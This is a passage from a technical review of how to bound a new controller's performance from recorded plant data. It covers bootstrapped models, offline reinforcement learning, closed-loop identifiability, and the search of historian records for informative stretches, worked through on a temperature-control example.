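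A sharper inequality could lower that figure, but unlimited data wouldn't settle the matter. The loss identifies the correct Q-function only if the data cover every combination of state and action. Suppose the engineer even knew that the Q-function was quadratic (true here apart from the clipping of the reward):

Q(y,u) = −(Ay² + Byu + Cu² + D).

Under the candidate's move, u = −2y, this becomes −(gy² + D), with g = A − 2B + 4C. Even an endless record from the deterministic incumbent gives only two equations for the four coefficients, D = 99g and A − 0.5B + 0.25C = 1 + 0.80g. These don't determine g, so they don't determine the candidate's return, which is −104g. The true g of 2.26 gives a return of −235, a g of 5.05 gives −526, the same as the incumbent's, and a g of 10 gives about −1,040. All three values satisfy every equation from the record exactly, so only the norm limit, which the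 engineer picked, can rule any of them out.

### Bootstrapped dynamics models

Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, model the plant instead of the returns. Their procedure is easy to carry out.

1. Draw as many trajectories as the record holds, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit a model of the dynamics to this sample.
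3. Simulate the candidate in the model and note its average return.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times, sort the results, and take the value that 5% of them fall below.

This method assumes that the fitted equations also hold for moves nobody recorded. Hanna and colleagues call these bounds "semi-safe", like the earlier bootstrap of importance-weighted returns. They tested the method on the car-on-a-hill problem, with 100 steps and data from a policy that chose every action at random. They also tested it on a world where a point mass steers between cliffs, with four state variables, linear motion and random noise. For each amount of data, they repeated the calculation 400 times on the first problem and 100 times on the second. Bootstrapped models came close to the true return with less data than bootstrapped importance sampling, and the error rates stayed near or below 5% except when data were extremely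 scarce.

Hanna and colleagues also tested a wrong model in the cliff world. They fitted it with squares and cubes of each variable but no linear term, although the true motion was linear. The resulting lower bound quickly settled at a value that was too low, and more data couldn't correct it. The error happened to be in the safe direction, but they warn that a wrong model can also produce a bound that is too high. They derive a limit on this error, but it contains the importance weight of the whole trajectory and the largest possible return, and they found it too loose to use as a correction.

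In the example, the engineer would fit y(t+1) = ay(t) + bu(t) by least squares. Since u is always −0.5y, the record determines only the combination a − 0.5b = 0.90, and the separate values of a and b depend on the software. If it drops the valve from the equation, the candidate looks no better than the incumbent, and the 95% lower bound on its average reward is about −5.4. If it uses the smallest coefficients that fit, a common default, it gets a = 0.72 and b = −0.36. The valve's effect then has the wrong sign, so the candidate's closed-loop coefficient becomes 1.44 and the simulated temperature grows without limit. Every resample gives nearly the same answer, so in the first case the interval is very narrow, even though the estimate depends on a software setting. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that data from a deterministic policy are "problematic for any method" because the actions lack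 variety.

With dither, a year of data instead gives b = 0.100 with a standard error of 0.007, and the 95% lower bound on the candidate's average reward is about −2.4. The candidate's true average is −2.29 and the incumbent's is −5.28. This is the first method in the example whose bound would justify the change, and it uses the same dithered record on which the importance weights failed. But most of the candidate's moves still lie far outside the recorded band, so the bound depends on the assumption that the valve's effect stays the same there. That assumption would fail if the valve stuck or was near the end of its travel.

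### Pessimistic and behaviour-regularised learning

Offline reinforcement learning uses recorded data to find a good controller, whereas the methods above try to bound the performance of a given one. Durkin, Stolte and Mercangöz (2025), in *HOFLON*, explain why the obvious approach, ordinary Q-learning, fails. It fits Q(state, action) to the reward plus γ times the highest Q-value available at the next state. That maximum includes actions nobody has tried, for which the fitted Q-value may be far too high. The learning process selects these errors and passes them back to earlier states, so the resulting controller chooses actions that won't produce the predicted returns.

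Pessimistic methods, of which conservative Q-learning is the best known, lower the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. Behaviour-regularised methods penalise the new controller for departing from the recorded moves. Implicit Q-learning avoids evaluating untried actions. It fits the value of each state with a squared error that counts underestimates more heavily than overestimates, so the fitted value moves from the average towards the best result that recorded actions support. It then trains a controller to copy the recorded moves, giving more weight to those that did better than expected.

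None of this adds variety that the record lacks. In the example, weighted copying returns the incumbent controller whatever the weights, just as baseline bootstrapping did.

The engineer also needs a bound on how often the procedure would approve a controller worse than the old one, and the usual tests of these methods don't provide it. Researchers usually run the learned controller in a simulator and report its score, which shows only how well that one controller did under the conditions tested.

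### Studies on process plants

DeepThermal (2022), a combustion-control system, comes closest to the engineer's situation because its data came from real coal-fired power stations. Its developers trained a simulator on historical operating data, then trained a controller on those data and filtered output from the simulator. They report that the system was deployed at four large plants in China and improved combustion efficiency in live experiments. Those experiments are stronger evidence than a simulator score, but they required running the new controller, which the engineer wants to avoid until a bound is available.

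*NeoRL-2* (2025) presents seven simulated benchmark tasks that imitate difficulties of real records, including delayed effects of actions and very conservative data from deployed control systems. On these tasks, current offline methods often failed to beat the controller that had collected the data.

The more favourable results come from simulators with more varied data. In *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction*, Durkin, Stolte and colleagues (2025) simulated a polymerisation reactor under proportional-integral controllers with randomised tunings. Plain imitation and implicit Q-learning left steady offsets and performed worse near the setpoints. To correct this, the researchers added a second network that scores each action, where lower is better. The network's structure makes the score convex in the action, so it has no false minima. At each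 step, the controller adjusts its proposed action to lower the score. The researchers claim that offline learning with this correction can outperform traditional control and remain stable in start-ups and grade changes. The score resembles a Lyapunov function, the decreasing quantity that control engineers use to prove stability, but it was not trained as one and so does not prove that the controller is stable.

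HOFLON, by three of the same researchers, learns to predict the return from each recorded state and action. At every step, it picks the action with the highest predicted return after subtracting penalties for unfamiliar state-action combinations and large moves. Its training data were 100 start-ups of the simulated reactor and 100 grade changes on a simulated paper machine. In each reactor run, the controller's gains were random fractions (between 0.3 and 1.0) of their base values. Durkin and colleagues report that, over 100 new simulated runs per plant, the average reward was higher than that of the best historical run on both plants. The new runs had the same kind of starting conditions and noise as the training data.

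In *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection*, Chan, Evripidou and colleagues (2026) re-examined the reactor case. They replaced the return predictor with a Gaussian process, a regression method that gives a standard deviation σ as well as a mean μ. They then chose the action with the highest μ − κσ, less a small penalty for large moves. They ran 15 simulated start-ups for each setting, one for each combination of five fitted predictors and three noise sequences.

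| Controller | Failed start-ups | Median reward | Lowest reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical controllers | 4 of 100 | 11,017 | 5,752 |
| HOFLON | 0 of 15 | 13,393 | 12,411 |
| HOFLON without the unfamiliarity penalty | 4 of 15 | 13,020 | −2,782 |
| Gaussian process, κ = 3 | 0 of 15 | 13,464 | 13,398 |
| Gaussian process, κ = 0 | 13 of 15 | −261,594 | −261,752 |

The last two rows use the same predictors, which explained about 98% of the variance in returns on historical runs held back from training. Without the pessimistic term, the new controller still caused thermal runaway. The historical controllers had kept the coolant between 340.1 and 344.4 K, while the new one could choose any temperature from 280 to 400 K. In the failed runs it chose 400 K, where it had no data, and the reactor passed 550 K. A second type of Gaussian process predicted the held-back runs equally well and failed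 in all 15 start-ups at κ = 0. Accuracy on the old controllers' data is therefore little evidence of how a new controller will perform outside the range of those data.

Chan and colleagues also derive a limit on how much worse the new controller can perform than past operation. The loss is at most the average of 2κσ plus the move penalty, divided by 1 − γ. With κ = 3, γ = 0.9 and the median σ of 4.3 from the held-back runs, the 2κσ term alone allows a loss of about 260, when perfect steady operation earns 500. They call the result a heuristic justification and not a guarantee, because it assumes that the Gaussian process's error limits hold at every state the new controller visits. If σ were accurate, κ = 3 would correspond to 99.87% confidence for a single action fixed in advance, but the controller picks the best-looking of several hundred actions at each step. They also chose κ = 3 on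 the same three noise sequences used for the results, and they did not vary the plant's parameters or disturbances.

The random gains matter as much as the algorithm. The reactor records come from 100 differently tuned controllers, so they contain different control actions in similar states, and a learning method can compare these actions and combine the better ones. Few plants retune a loop 100 times, and the engineer's current controller has kept one gain all year.

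## Checking whether feedback data identify the plant

Fitting a model to the plain record gave results that depended on a software setting, because the incumbent controller always moves the valve in proportion to the temperature. Control engineers have worked on this problem, called closed-loop identification, for about fifty years. Identification means fitting a dynamic model to recorded inputs and outputs. A plant is identifiable if only one set of model parameters is consistent with unlimited data of the given kind.

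### Two plants with the same record

Write the plant with unknown coefficients a and b, and the incumbent with gain k:

y(t+1) = a y(t) + b u(t) + e(t), u(t) = −k y(t).

Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y(t+1) = (a − bk) y(t) + e(t).

The record therefore depends on a and b only through a − bk. With k = 0.5, we can estimate this combination from a year of rows as 0.90 with a standard error of 0.0015, but we can't estimate a and b separately. Gustavsson, Ljung and Söderström (1976), in *Identification of Processes in Closed Loop*, describe the whole family of solutions. Adding any number γ to b and γk to a gives a plant that fits exactly as well. They point out that knowing the controller's gain doesn't help separate a and b.

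Taking γ = −0.15 gives a second plant that the engineer can't rule out.

| | Plant A (the true one) | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.875 |
| b | 0.10 | −0.05 |
| Coefficient under the incumbent | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Variance under the incumbent | 5.26 | 5.26 |
| Coefficient under the candidate | 0.75 | 0.975 |
| Variance under the candidate | 2.29 | 20.3 |

In plant B, opening the valve cools the tank slightly, so the incumbent always pushes the temperature the wrong way. Nobody notices, because the tank returns to its setpoint by itself faster than the tank in plant A does. The candidate pushes four times as hard, and the variance rises to almost four times the incumbent's.

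In this example, no method can compute a useful lower bound on the candidate's average reward from such a record. Suppose L is a valid 95% lower bound. In plant B the candidate's average reward is about −19, allowing for the clipping of large deviations, so L must be at or below that value in at least 95% of records. Plant A produces the same records with the same probabilities, so L is also that low in at least 95% of plant A's records, even though the candidate would score −2.29 there.

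The candidate does worse on other plants in the family. Its coefficient is 0.90 − 1.5b, which exceeds 1 when b is below −0.067. The temperature then diverges, and the average reward falls to its minimum of −100. A method that is also valid for those plants must return −100 at least 95% of the time, which is vacuous. The argument doesn't depend on the length of the record or the type of estimator, so it applies to importance weights, visit counts and fitted models.

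Only an assumption from outside the record can exclude plant B. Gustavsson and colleagues note that b is identifiable if a is known. In the example, b = (a − 0.90)/0.5, so an error of 0.01 in a causes an error of 0.02 in b. A limit on b from the valve's physics would also help.

Closed-loop data can identify more about a plant when the engineer fixes more of its physics in advance. In *Estimation of Heat Transfer Coefficient in Heat Exchangers from closed-loop data*, Anantharaman, Gonzalez Rojas and colleagues (2025) begin with a simple loop in which the time constant can be identified, but the plant's gain can't be separated from the controller's unknown gain. They then show that if a heat exchanger's energy balance is known except for the heat transfer coefficient, which falls as the surfaces foul, the coefficient can be identified under a proportional controller with unknown gain and a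 constant setpoint. They leave other kinds of controller for later work.

### Optimal controllers have the same problem

A better incumbent controller wouldn't produce better data. In the linear-quadratic regulator problem, where the plant is linear and the cost is quadratic, the best possible controller sets the input in proportion to the state, so its records have the same defect as the incumbent's.

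Researchers have studied how this affects an algorithm that learns such a controller while running the plant. They measure its regret, the extra cost it accumulates over T steps compared with the best controller. *Logarithmic Regret for Learning Linear Quadratic Regulators Efficiently* (2020) gives algorithms whose regret grows only as the square of log T in two cases. In the first, b is known and a isn't. In the second, a is known, b isn't, and the best controller's gain matrix has full rank, so every combination of inputs varies. The second case matches the example, where b can be calculated from a known a and a gain of 0.5. If the best controller's gain is close to zero, the valve hardly moves and its effect stays hidden. The paper proves that any algorithm then has regret of at least order √T.

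*Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (2022) calls a system locally uninformative when running it optimally gives no information about some small change in its parameters. If ignoring that change would also make control worse, logarithmic regret is impossible and the algorithm has to experiment substantially. Ziemann and Sandberg treated the case of an unknown b earlier, in *On Uninformative Optimal Policies in Adaptive LQR with Unknown B-Matrix* (2021), and *Controller Identifiability* (2026) shows that the boundary between the two regret rates is still a research topic. All these algorithms can disturb the plant when they need to, but the engineer has only the data already recorded in the historian.

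### Effects with the wrong sign

An analyst who ignores the feedback can get a definite answer with the wrong sign. In the example, u = −0.5y, so the recorded temperature is always −2 times the recorded valve position. Regressing temperature on valve position would give a slope of −2, the inverse of the controller, as if opening the valve by one unit lowered the temperature by 2 degrees. The true long-run effect is a rise of b/(1 − a) = 0.1/0.05 = 2 degrees. Gustavsson and colleagues warn that correlation and spectral methods also recover the inverse of the controller whenever an analyst applies them directly to feedback data, since these methods don't require the input to come before its effect.

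The same thing happens on real units. Siang and colleagues report, citing Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor (1994), that coefficients change sign in models fitted to closed-loop data. They also repeat a 1991 example from MacGregor and colleagues about a distillation column, where returning more condensed liquid to the top (the reflux) makes the overhead product purer. But the controller and the operators raise the reflux whenever purity drops, so the records show high reflux together with low purity. An analyst who didn't know distillation would conclude that reflux lowers purity.

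Errors in the archive can mislead the engineer even when the time order is correct. Suppose the historian stores the valve position exactly but adds to each stored temperature a random error of 0.1 degrees that was absent from the controller's input. The stored valve position then reflects the temperature more accurately than the stored temperature does. A regression of the next temperature on both signals puts all the weight on the valve, and estimates a = 0 and b = −1.8. With a year of data, the standard error of b is about 0.07, so the wrong sign looks certain. If the error is in the stored valve positions instead, the regression gives a = 0.90 and b = 0.

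### What restores identifiability

The fixed relation between temperature and valve causes the problem, so anything that breaks it helps. Gustavsson and colleagues prove that the plant is identifiable under any feedback if every input has an independent outside signal, such as a varying setpoint. Without such signals, switching between controllers can also make the plant identifiable. The number of different controllers must be at least one plus the ratio of inputs to outputs, so a loop with one input and one output needs at least two.

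Suppose somebody had raised the incumbent's gain from 0.5 to 0.8 in June. The closed-loop coefficient would have fallen from 0.90 to 0.87, and b is that drop divided by the 0.3 increase in gain. Half a year of data at each gain would give an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.01. This assumes that only the gain changed. If fouling had also moved a by 0.01, the estimate of b would be off by about 0.03.

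Delay can work without any change of controller. Suppose the valve takes one extra step to act, so that the plant responds to u(t−1). Under the incumbent,

y(t+1) = 0.95 y(t) − 0.05 y(t−1) + e(t).

The two coefficients now multiply different past temperatures, so the engineer can estimate them separately. The second is −bk, and since the gain k is known, dividing by −k gives b. After a year, the standard error of b is 0.007, and the estimate from the dithered record was no more precise.

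A more complicated controller helps for a similar reason. It uses several past temperatures, and a simple plant can't imitate all of their effects. Hu, Zachariah and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Experiment Design for Closed-Loop Identification of ARMAX Systems*, restate the general condition for models of the form

A y(t) = B u(t − n_d) + C e(t).

A, B and C are polynomials that combine present and past values of each signal. Their orders n_a, n_b and n_c count the past values, and n_d is the delay beyond the usual one step. The controller is a ratio L/M of two such polynomials, with orders n_l for past temperatures and n_m for past valve positions. With a constant setpoint and no added signal, the data are informative enough to identify the model if

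γ = n_p + min(n_a − n_l − n_d, n_b − n_m) < 0,

where n_p = min(n_c, max(n_a + n_m, n_b + n_l + n_d)).

The proof shows that if two plants produce the same record, they can differ only by multiples of some polynomial of degree γ or less. When γ is negative, that polynomial must be zero, so the plants are identical. A larger n_l, n_m or n_d lowers γ, while a more complicated plant raises it.

| Loop | γ | Identifiable without an outside signal |
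|---|---|---|
| Example, proportional control | 1 | No |
| Example, one extra step of delay | 0 | Yes |
| Example, with integral action | 0 | Yes |
| Example, with both | −1 | Yes |
| Second-order plant of Hu and colleagues, no extra delay | 2 | No |
| The same plant, three steps of extra delay | −1 | Yes |

The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so it doesn't decide the two cases with γ = 0. *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop* (Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung, 1975) derives necessary and sufficient conditions that cover both cases. The difference between the two plants' B is the polynomial in the proof multiplied by M. M starts with 1, but B has no term for the present valve position, so the polynomial can't be a non-zero constant, and the plants' B can differ only if its degree is at least one.

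Even when feedback data can identify a plant, the estimates can take a long time to converge. Hu and colleagues simulated their second-order plant 100 times under proportional-integral control. With the extra delay, the estimates converged without any added signal, but they converged much faster with an added signal that moved the output by at most 2% of its setpoint.

Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, found a similar gap on a simulated heated tank with a time constant of 200 seconds and a delay of 30 seconds. With one setpoint step in the middle of a 5,000-second run, the estimated time constant had a spread of about 5.5 seconds. Without the step, the spread was 90 seconds, even after they discarded about 20 estimates above 400 seconds.

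Their results also show why the logging interval matters. The condition depends on the delay measured in samples, and a 30-second delay is three samples at a 10-second interval but none at a 50-second interval. In the tank simulations without a setpoint step, the estimates were accurate only at intervals of up to 30 seconds. A plant that could be identified from the original data may therefore not be identifiable from an hourly export.

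### Ten days with integral action

Now add an integral term of 0.02 times the summed deviation to the incumbent, making it a proportional-integral controller:

u(t) = −0.5 y(t) − 0.02 [ y(t) + y(t−1) + … ].

The temperature behaves almost as before, with a variance of 5.27 instead of 5.26. But the valve position now depends on the accumulated deviation as well as the present one, so the same temperature occurs with many valve positions. The accumulated deviation has a standard deviation of about 50. Multiplied by 0.02, it gives the valve position a variance of about 1.0 at any given temperature, four times what the dither supplied.

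If the model is correct, the standard error of b after n steps is about 1/√n, so it would be about 0.02 after 2,500 steps, or ten days. The 95% lower bound on the candidate's average reward would then be about −2.8, well above the incumbent's −5.27. As with the dithered record, this bound assumes that b is the same for moves unlike those recorded.

Durand Solis (2025), in *Effect of the Number of Samples on Parameter Bias*, simulated three first-order plants with delay under routine feedback control and found that they needed a similar amount of data, at least 2,000 samples, for accurate and nearly unbiased estimates. With fewer samples, the usual large-sample confidence intervals were often too narrow. An alternative method, sign-perturbed sums, kept its stated coverage, assuming independent and symmetric noise.

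### How the noise model decides the answer

The ten-day result assumes that the disturbance is white noise, so each value is independent of the earlier ones. With no outside signal, the valve moves only in response to past disturbances. The engineer can separate the valve's effect from the disturbance's only if she knows how disturbances behave without the valve.

Suppose the disturbance is a random walk, which drifts without returning to any fixed level, but the model treats it as white noise. Integral action moves the valve to cancel the drift, so the temperature stays near its setpoint while the valve wanders. The record then shows nearly the same temperatures after widely different valve positions, so the estimate of b tends to zero, and the valve appears to have less effect the better the controller cancels the disturbance.

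A drift too small to see on a temperature plot can bias the estimate of b. Adding a random walk with steps of standard deviation 0.003 to the white disturbance raises the temperature variance by only 0.02. Yet the estimate gets worse with more data, even as its stated standard error shrinks. After ten days it is typically about 0.07 instead of 0.10, and after a year it is about 0.01, with a stated standard error of 0.001.

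The delayed plant is sensitive to fast disturbances instead. The estimate of b almost doubles, to 0.19, if a twentieth of each disturbance carries over into the next step, and it falls to −0.08 if a tenth carries over with the opposite sign. The usual check looks for leftover correlation in the model's errors, but here that correlation is at most about 0.005, with a standard error of 0.003 after a year, so the check would probably miss it.

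The remedy is a noise model that can describe the real disturbance. Ljung and Forssell (1999), in *An alternative motivation for the indirect approach to closed-loop identification*, trace the bias to the correlation between input and noise, and show how to set up the noise model to avoid it. In a simulated example from Linköping University lecture slides, where the right noise order is known, a model with a separate noise part of that order recovers the plant accurately from closed-loop data.

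Giving the noise model more freedom makes estimates of the plant less precise, sometimes much less. In the delayed example, if the engineer also estimates how much of each disturbance carries over, the standard error of b after a year rises from 0.007 to 0.12, which is larger than b itself. Getting it back to 0.007 would take over 300 years of data.

When the incumbent controller has an integral term, giving the plant model extra freedom can allow an entirely different plant to fit the same data. For example, the two plants below produce the same record under that controller.

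| | True plant | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| a | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| b | 0.10 | 1.32 |
| Time constant with the valve left alone | 2 hours | 15 minutes |
| Disturbance | White | 92% carries over to the next step |
| Coefficient under the candidate | 0.75 | −1.99 |

The alternative is a fast tank with a powerful valve and slowly changing disturbances. Under the candidate controller, its temperature would cross the setpoint at every step, and its deviation would nearly double each time. The record can't exclude this plant, so a model that allows persistent disturbances can't support the bound of −2.8. An engineer who knows that the tank takes hours to respond could rule out this plant, but only by using knowledge from outside the ten days of data.

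The engineer also can't determine the model's order from the record. In the delayed example, a tank with second-order dynamics and a disconnected valve would follow the same equation, with the −0.05 coming from the tank itself. Gustavsson and colleagues prove this in general for a fixed linear controller when there is no noise or outside signal. For any plant, they construct higher-order plants that produce the same data, and they conclude that nobody can test identifiability afterwards from the data alone. The γ in the theorem depends on the true orders, so the engineer has to know them beforehand.

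### Direct, indirect and joint identification

Engineers have three main ways to fit a model to feedback data. *Closed-loop identification revisited* (Forssell and Ljung, 1999) puts all three into one framework based on prediction errors and compares how they behave as the amount of data grows.

In direct identification, the engineer ignores the feedback and fits the next temperature to the recorded temperatures and valve positions, as if somebody had chosen those positions freely. The calculations with delay and integral action used this method. It requires a correct noise model but no knowledge of the controller.

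Indirect identification starts with the closed loop as a whole. The engineer fits the response of the temperature to an outside signal such as the setpoint, and then solves for the plant using the known controller. In the example with a varying setpoint r, the first step gives

y(t+1) = 0.90 y(t) + 0.05 r(t) + e(t).

The coefficient of r is bk, so b = 0.05/0.5 = 0.10, and a = 0.90 + 0.05 = 0.95. Any error in the controller's description carries over into the plant estimate. If the tuning sheet wrongly gave the gain as 0.6, the engineer would get b = 0.083. Gevers, Ljung and Van den Hof explain in *Asymptotic Variance Expressions for Closed-Loop Identification* that researchers developed the newer indirect methods mainly because direct identification is biased when the model is only approximate.

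Joint input-output identification treats the temperature and the valve position as two outputs of one system driven by noise. The engineer fits a model to both and separates it into plant and controller. The engineer doesn't need to know the controller's settings, but the method assumes that the controller is linear. The version by Caines and Chan that Gustavsson and colleagues review also requires a disturbance in the feedback path itself and a delay somewhere in the loop. The plain incumbent has no such disturbance, because the valve position follows exactly from the temperature.

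| Approach | The engineer must know | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | A noise model that can describe the real disturbance | Bias from a wrong noise model |
| Indirect | The controller's exact settings and any outside signal | Errors in the controller's description |
| Joint | That the controller is linear and has its own source of variation | Failure when the valve follows the temperature exactly |

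If direct identification with an efficient method and the right model fails, no other method based on the same input and output signals will succeed. Gustavsson and colleagues show that direct and indirect identification have essentially the same identifiability conditions, though Pelckmans (2010) notes in a lecture that the two can still give different estimates from the same data.

The choice of identification method matters more for a constrained predictive controller. Model predictive control calculates a series of future moves that minimises a predicted cost within limits on valves and temperatures, makes the first move, and repeats the calculation at the next step. The relation between measurement and move changes when a limit becomes active, so the controller has no single linear formula that an engineer could use in the indirect method or recover with the joint one. Sotomayor and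 Odloak recommend the direct method for this reason in *Internal Excitation Approaches for Closed-loop Identification of Processes Controlled by MPC*. They also caution that the controller may leave too little movement in routine data, in which case the plant needs a test signal.

The valve's limits supply some information about the plant. Gustavsson and colleagues show that feedback can destroy identifiability only when the relation between the signals is linear, constant in time and free of noise, and a valve that reaches the end of its travel makes that relation nonlinear. In the earlier example, where the valve can move only 3 units either way and b is 0.10, the few rows in which the proportional incumbent reaches a limit would give an estimate of b with a standard error of about 0.07 after a year. This estimate would come entirely from the largest deviations, where a real plant is least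 likely to follow a linear model.

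## Using informative stretches and physical knowledge before testing the plant

Few control loops run for years under one fixed rule and one setpoint. Operators switch them to manual and move the valve, planners ask for a different temperature, and someone retunes the controller or switches the loop to another one. Any of these events can break the fixed relation between temperature and valve that hides the valve's effect. The engineer can search the plant's data historian for them before asking for a deliberate test.

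### What one setpoint change reveals

Suppose somebody raised the setpoint in the worked example by 5 degrees, and the record covers one day before the change and one day after. The incumbent has no integral action, so the temperature rises by only 2.5 degrees on average. A model fitted to these two days estimates the valve's effect, b, with a standard error of about 0.04. The true value is 0.10, so the 95% lower bound on b would typically be about 0.03. A record at a constant setpoint could not give a lower bound this high, however long it was.

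Hidden causes can bias this estimate too. If planners raised the setpoint because a colder feed was arriving, the feed could cancel the temperature rise and make the valve seem to have no effect.

A search for natural experiments of this kind therefore needs more than the measurements:

1. Divide the record into manual and automatic stretches with the mode tag.
2. List every valve move in manual, every setpoint change, every change of tuning and every switch between controllers. Tuning changes may appear only in the maintenance records.
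3. For each event, take the data from shortly before the move until the process settles or something else changes.
4. Read the shift log for the reason, and set aside events that coincided with a feed change, a repair or an upset.
5. Fit the same model to each remaining event. If the estimates differ by much more than their standard errors, the plant changed between events or a hidden cause was at work.

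### An algorithm for the search

Bittencourt, Isaksson, Peretzki and Forsman (2015) automated the search for informative stretches in records from single loops. Their algorithm looks for changes in the valve position when the loop is in manual and changes in the setpoint when it is in automatic. It skips automatic operation at a constant setpoint because, in their experience, such data very rarely lead to useful models, even first-order ones.

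The algorithm scales the signals to lie between 0 and 1 and then applies five tests, with the cheapest first.

1. **Mode.** The loop has stayed in one mode for a minimum number of readings.
2. **Change detection.** The valve position (in manual) or the setpoint (in automatic) has jumped by more than a small threshold.
3. **Response.** A running variance of the measurement, which gives recent readings more weight, exceeds a threshold such as the square of 1% of the instrument's range.
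4. **Conditioning.** The algorithm builds the information matrix, R = Σ λ^(k−i) φ(i)φ(i)ᵀ, where φ(i) holds the past inputs and outputs that the model uses to predict reading i, and λ is slightly below one so that old readings fade. If two of these signals always move together, R is nearly singular and tiny errors in the data cause large errors in the model. The ratio of the smallest singular value of R to the largest must therefore exceed a threshold.
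5. **Dependence.** Past inputs must improve the prediction of the output beyond what its own past provides, a property called Granger causality. The algorithm computes s = b̂ᵀ Σ⁻¹ b̂, where b̂ holds the estimated input coefficients and Σ their covariance, and compares s with a chi-squared distribution.

The algorithm returns each stretch that passes, starting a little before the move, with its largest s as a quality score.

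The fifth test is necessary because the fourth does not account for the size of the valve's effect relative to the noise. In one manual stretch from a temperature loop, the valve hardly moved while an outside disturbance swung the temperature. The stretch passed the response and conditioning tests and failed only the dependence test.

The model uses Laguerre functions, a family of filters that can approximate a delay. The engineer therefore needs to know only an upper limit on the dead time (the delay before a valve move has any effect), a rough time constant, and whether the loop integrates, as a tank level does.

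Bittencourt and colleagues ran the algorithm on 37 months of uncompressed data from 195 loops at a Perstorp chemical plant. At four readings a minute, this came to almost 1.15 billion samples, which a desktop computer searched in 168 minutes. The algorithm found every stretch in which engineers were known to have run step tests in manual, and models fitted to the selected stretches closely resembled those from the tests. But the selected stretches included the tests themselves, so the results are stronger evidence that the algorithm detects movement than that ordinary operation gives models as good as those from step tests.

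*Analysis of the Informative Data of Industrial Data-Based Modelling* (Yuan, Xu and Liang, 2019) cites this work as concluding that almost 1.5% of the records contained useful information. The original figure, about 1.45%, is the share of samples that the algorithm selected as possibly suitable. Different thresholds would have given a different share, and the algorithm never assessed the constant-setpoint data. Spread evenly, 1.45% would be 16 days per loop, but many of the selected stretches came from flow loops, whose setpoints changed often, so a temperature loop could have far less.

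### What other search methods must know

In *Data Quality Assessment for System Identification*, Shardt and Huang assess the constant-setpoint data that Bittencourt and colleagues skip. They put the signals used by the model into a matrix A, with one row per reading, and calculate the condition number of AᵀA, which is the ratio of its largest eigenvalue to its smallest. The data pass if this number is below a threshold, often 10,000. For the old proportional controller, the valve column is −0.5 times the temperature column, so the smallest eigenvalue is zero and the data correctly fail.

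With integral action, the condition number in the example is about 9, so the record passes easily, but the fast tank with the powerful valve fits the same record equally well. The test also can't detect a wrong noise model or faulty storage. With the incumbent proportional controller, a random error of 0.1 degrees in the stored temperatures would lower the condition number from infinity to about 3,300. The data would then pass, even though a model fitted to them gives the valve's effect the wrong sign. They would also pass the dependence test of Bittencourt and colleagues, whose algorithm would reject them only because the setpoint never moved.

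Shardt and Huang tried their method on a heated tank under four operating conditions, with the temperature setpoint constant. The condition numbers were between 2 and 29, and they describe the fitted models as close to those from step tests. But at one reading per second, the coefficients they report imply time constants of about 76, 200, 333 and 100 seconds, compared with 52, 73, 133 and 56 seconds from the step tests. Shardt and Huang acknowledge that the step tests may contain errors too, but a gap this large shows that a low condition number doesn't ensure an accurate model.

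Shardt and Shah, in *Segmentation Methods for Model Identification from Historical Process Data*, studied an earlier version of the Laguerre algorithm. It usually found when the process changed, but split the record into too many pieces. For integrating processes, no setting gave close to the right number of pieces. They proposed merging neighbouring pieces with similar signal entropy. Signal entropy compares how much the output moves in total with how much the input moves, so it should stay roughly constant while the process is unchanged.

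In *Data selection for system identification (DS4SID)*, Arengas and Kroll (2020) set the ends of each stretch by how fast a norm of the information matrix changes, which they say reduces false detections. Their method doesn't require scaled data and can handle several inputs. It estimates the model with instrumental variables, which are signals related to the input but not to the noise, so it tolerates disturbances that persist from one reading to the next.

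Other methods use the shape of the signals to find informative stretches. Santo (2020), in *Data Mining Techniques Applied to Historical Data of Industrial Processes*, describes one by Wang and colleagues that finds change points without a process model. The method then checks for significant changes within and between the resulting intervals, and joins the useful ones. Xing, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Identification of Multiple First-Order Continuous-Time Dynamic Models From Special Segments*, look for stretches that start and end in steady state with a large change in between. Manikandan and Rengaswamy (2019), in *Hierarchical Multilabel Segmentation for System Identification Using Historical Data*, repeatedly halve the record and label each part by its information content and whether it contains a disturbance.

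| Method | What the engineer must supply | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bittencourt and colleagues | Longest dead time, rough time constant, whether the loop integrates | Skips constant setpoints and handles one loop at a time |
| Shardt and Huang | Model order and dead time | Passes data despite a wrong noise model or faulty storage |
| Arengas and Kroll | A model structure | Evidence from a laboratory-scale plant |
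| Wang and colleagues | The size of change that counts | May mistake a simultaneous disturbance for the valve's effect |
| Xing and colleagues | That the process is first-order | Needs a steady start and end |
| Manikandan and Rengaswamy | Little or no annotation | Evidence from simulated systems |

Units with several inputs are harder, because two inputs that always move together make the information matrix singular. Santo searched the records of a petrochemical furnace and found few stretches in which all the inputs moved enough, so he had to combine several to fit a model. In *Comparison of Semirigorous and Empirical Models Derived Using Data Quality Assessment Methods*, Brooks, le Roux and colleagues (2021) searched 23 weeks of data from an ore mill at a South African platinum plant. Models fitted to routine operation were generally worse than models fitted to three days of planned step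 tests. Brooks and colleagues recommend the routine models as a starting point for automated testing, which is a much less demanding use than certifying a controller.

### Selection bias

Operators often take a loop out of automatic because something is wrong. If the valve was sticking, data from the manual stretch will make it look weaker than it would normally be under the candidate controller. If the unit was starting up at half its usual flow, liquid stayed in the tank twice as long, so both the time constant and the valve's long-run effect were about twice their normal values. A model can describe such a stretch accurately and still be wrong for normal operation.

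Setpoint changes made on a fixed schedule are less affected by this bias and by hidden causes, because the schedule doesn't depend on the state of the plant.

The search adds another bias. Suppose each stretch gives an estimate of b with a standard error of 0.05, and the engineer keeps only those whose estimate differs significantly from zero at the 5% level. About half the stretches pass, and their estimates average 0.14 instead of 0.10, because a stretch is more likely to pass when noise exaggerates the valve's effect. The candidate would then look better than it is. The engineer can avoid this bias by selecting stretches only by the size of the valve or setpoint move and using every selected stretch, whatever its estimate.

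### What physical knowledge adds

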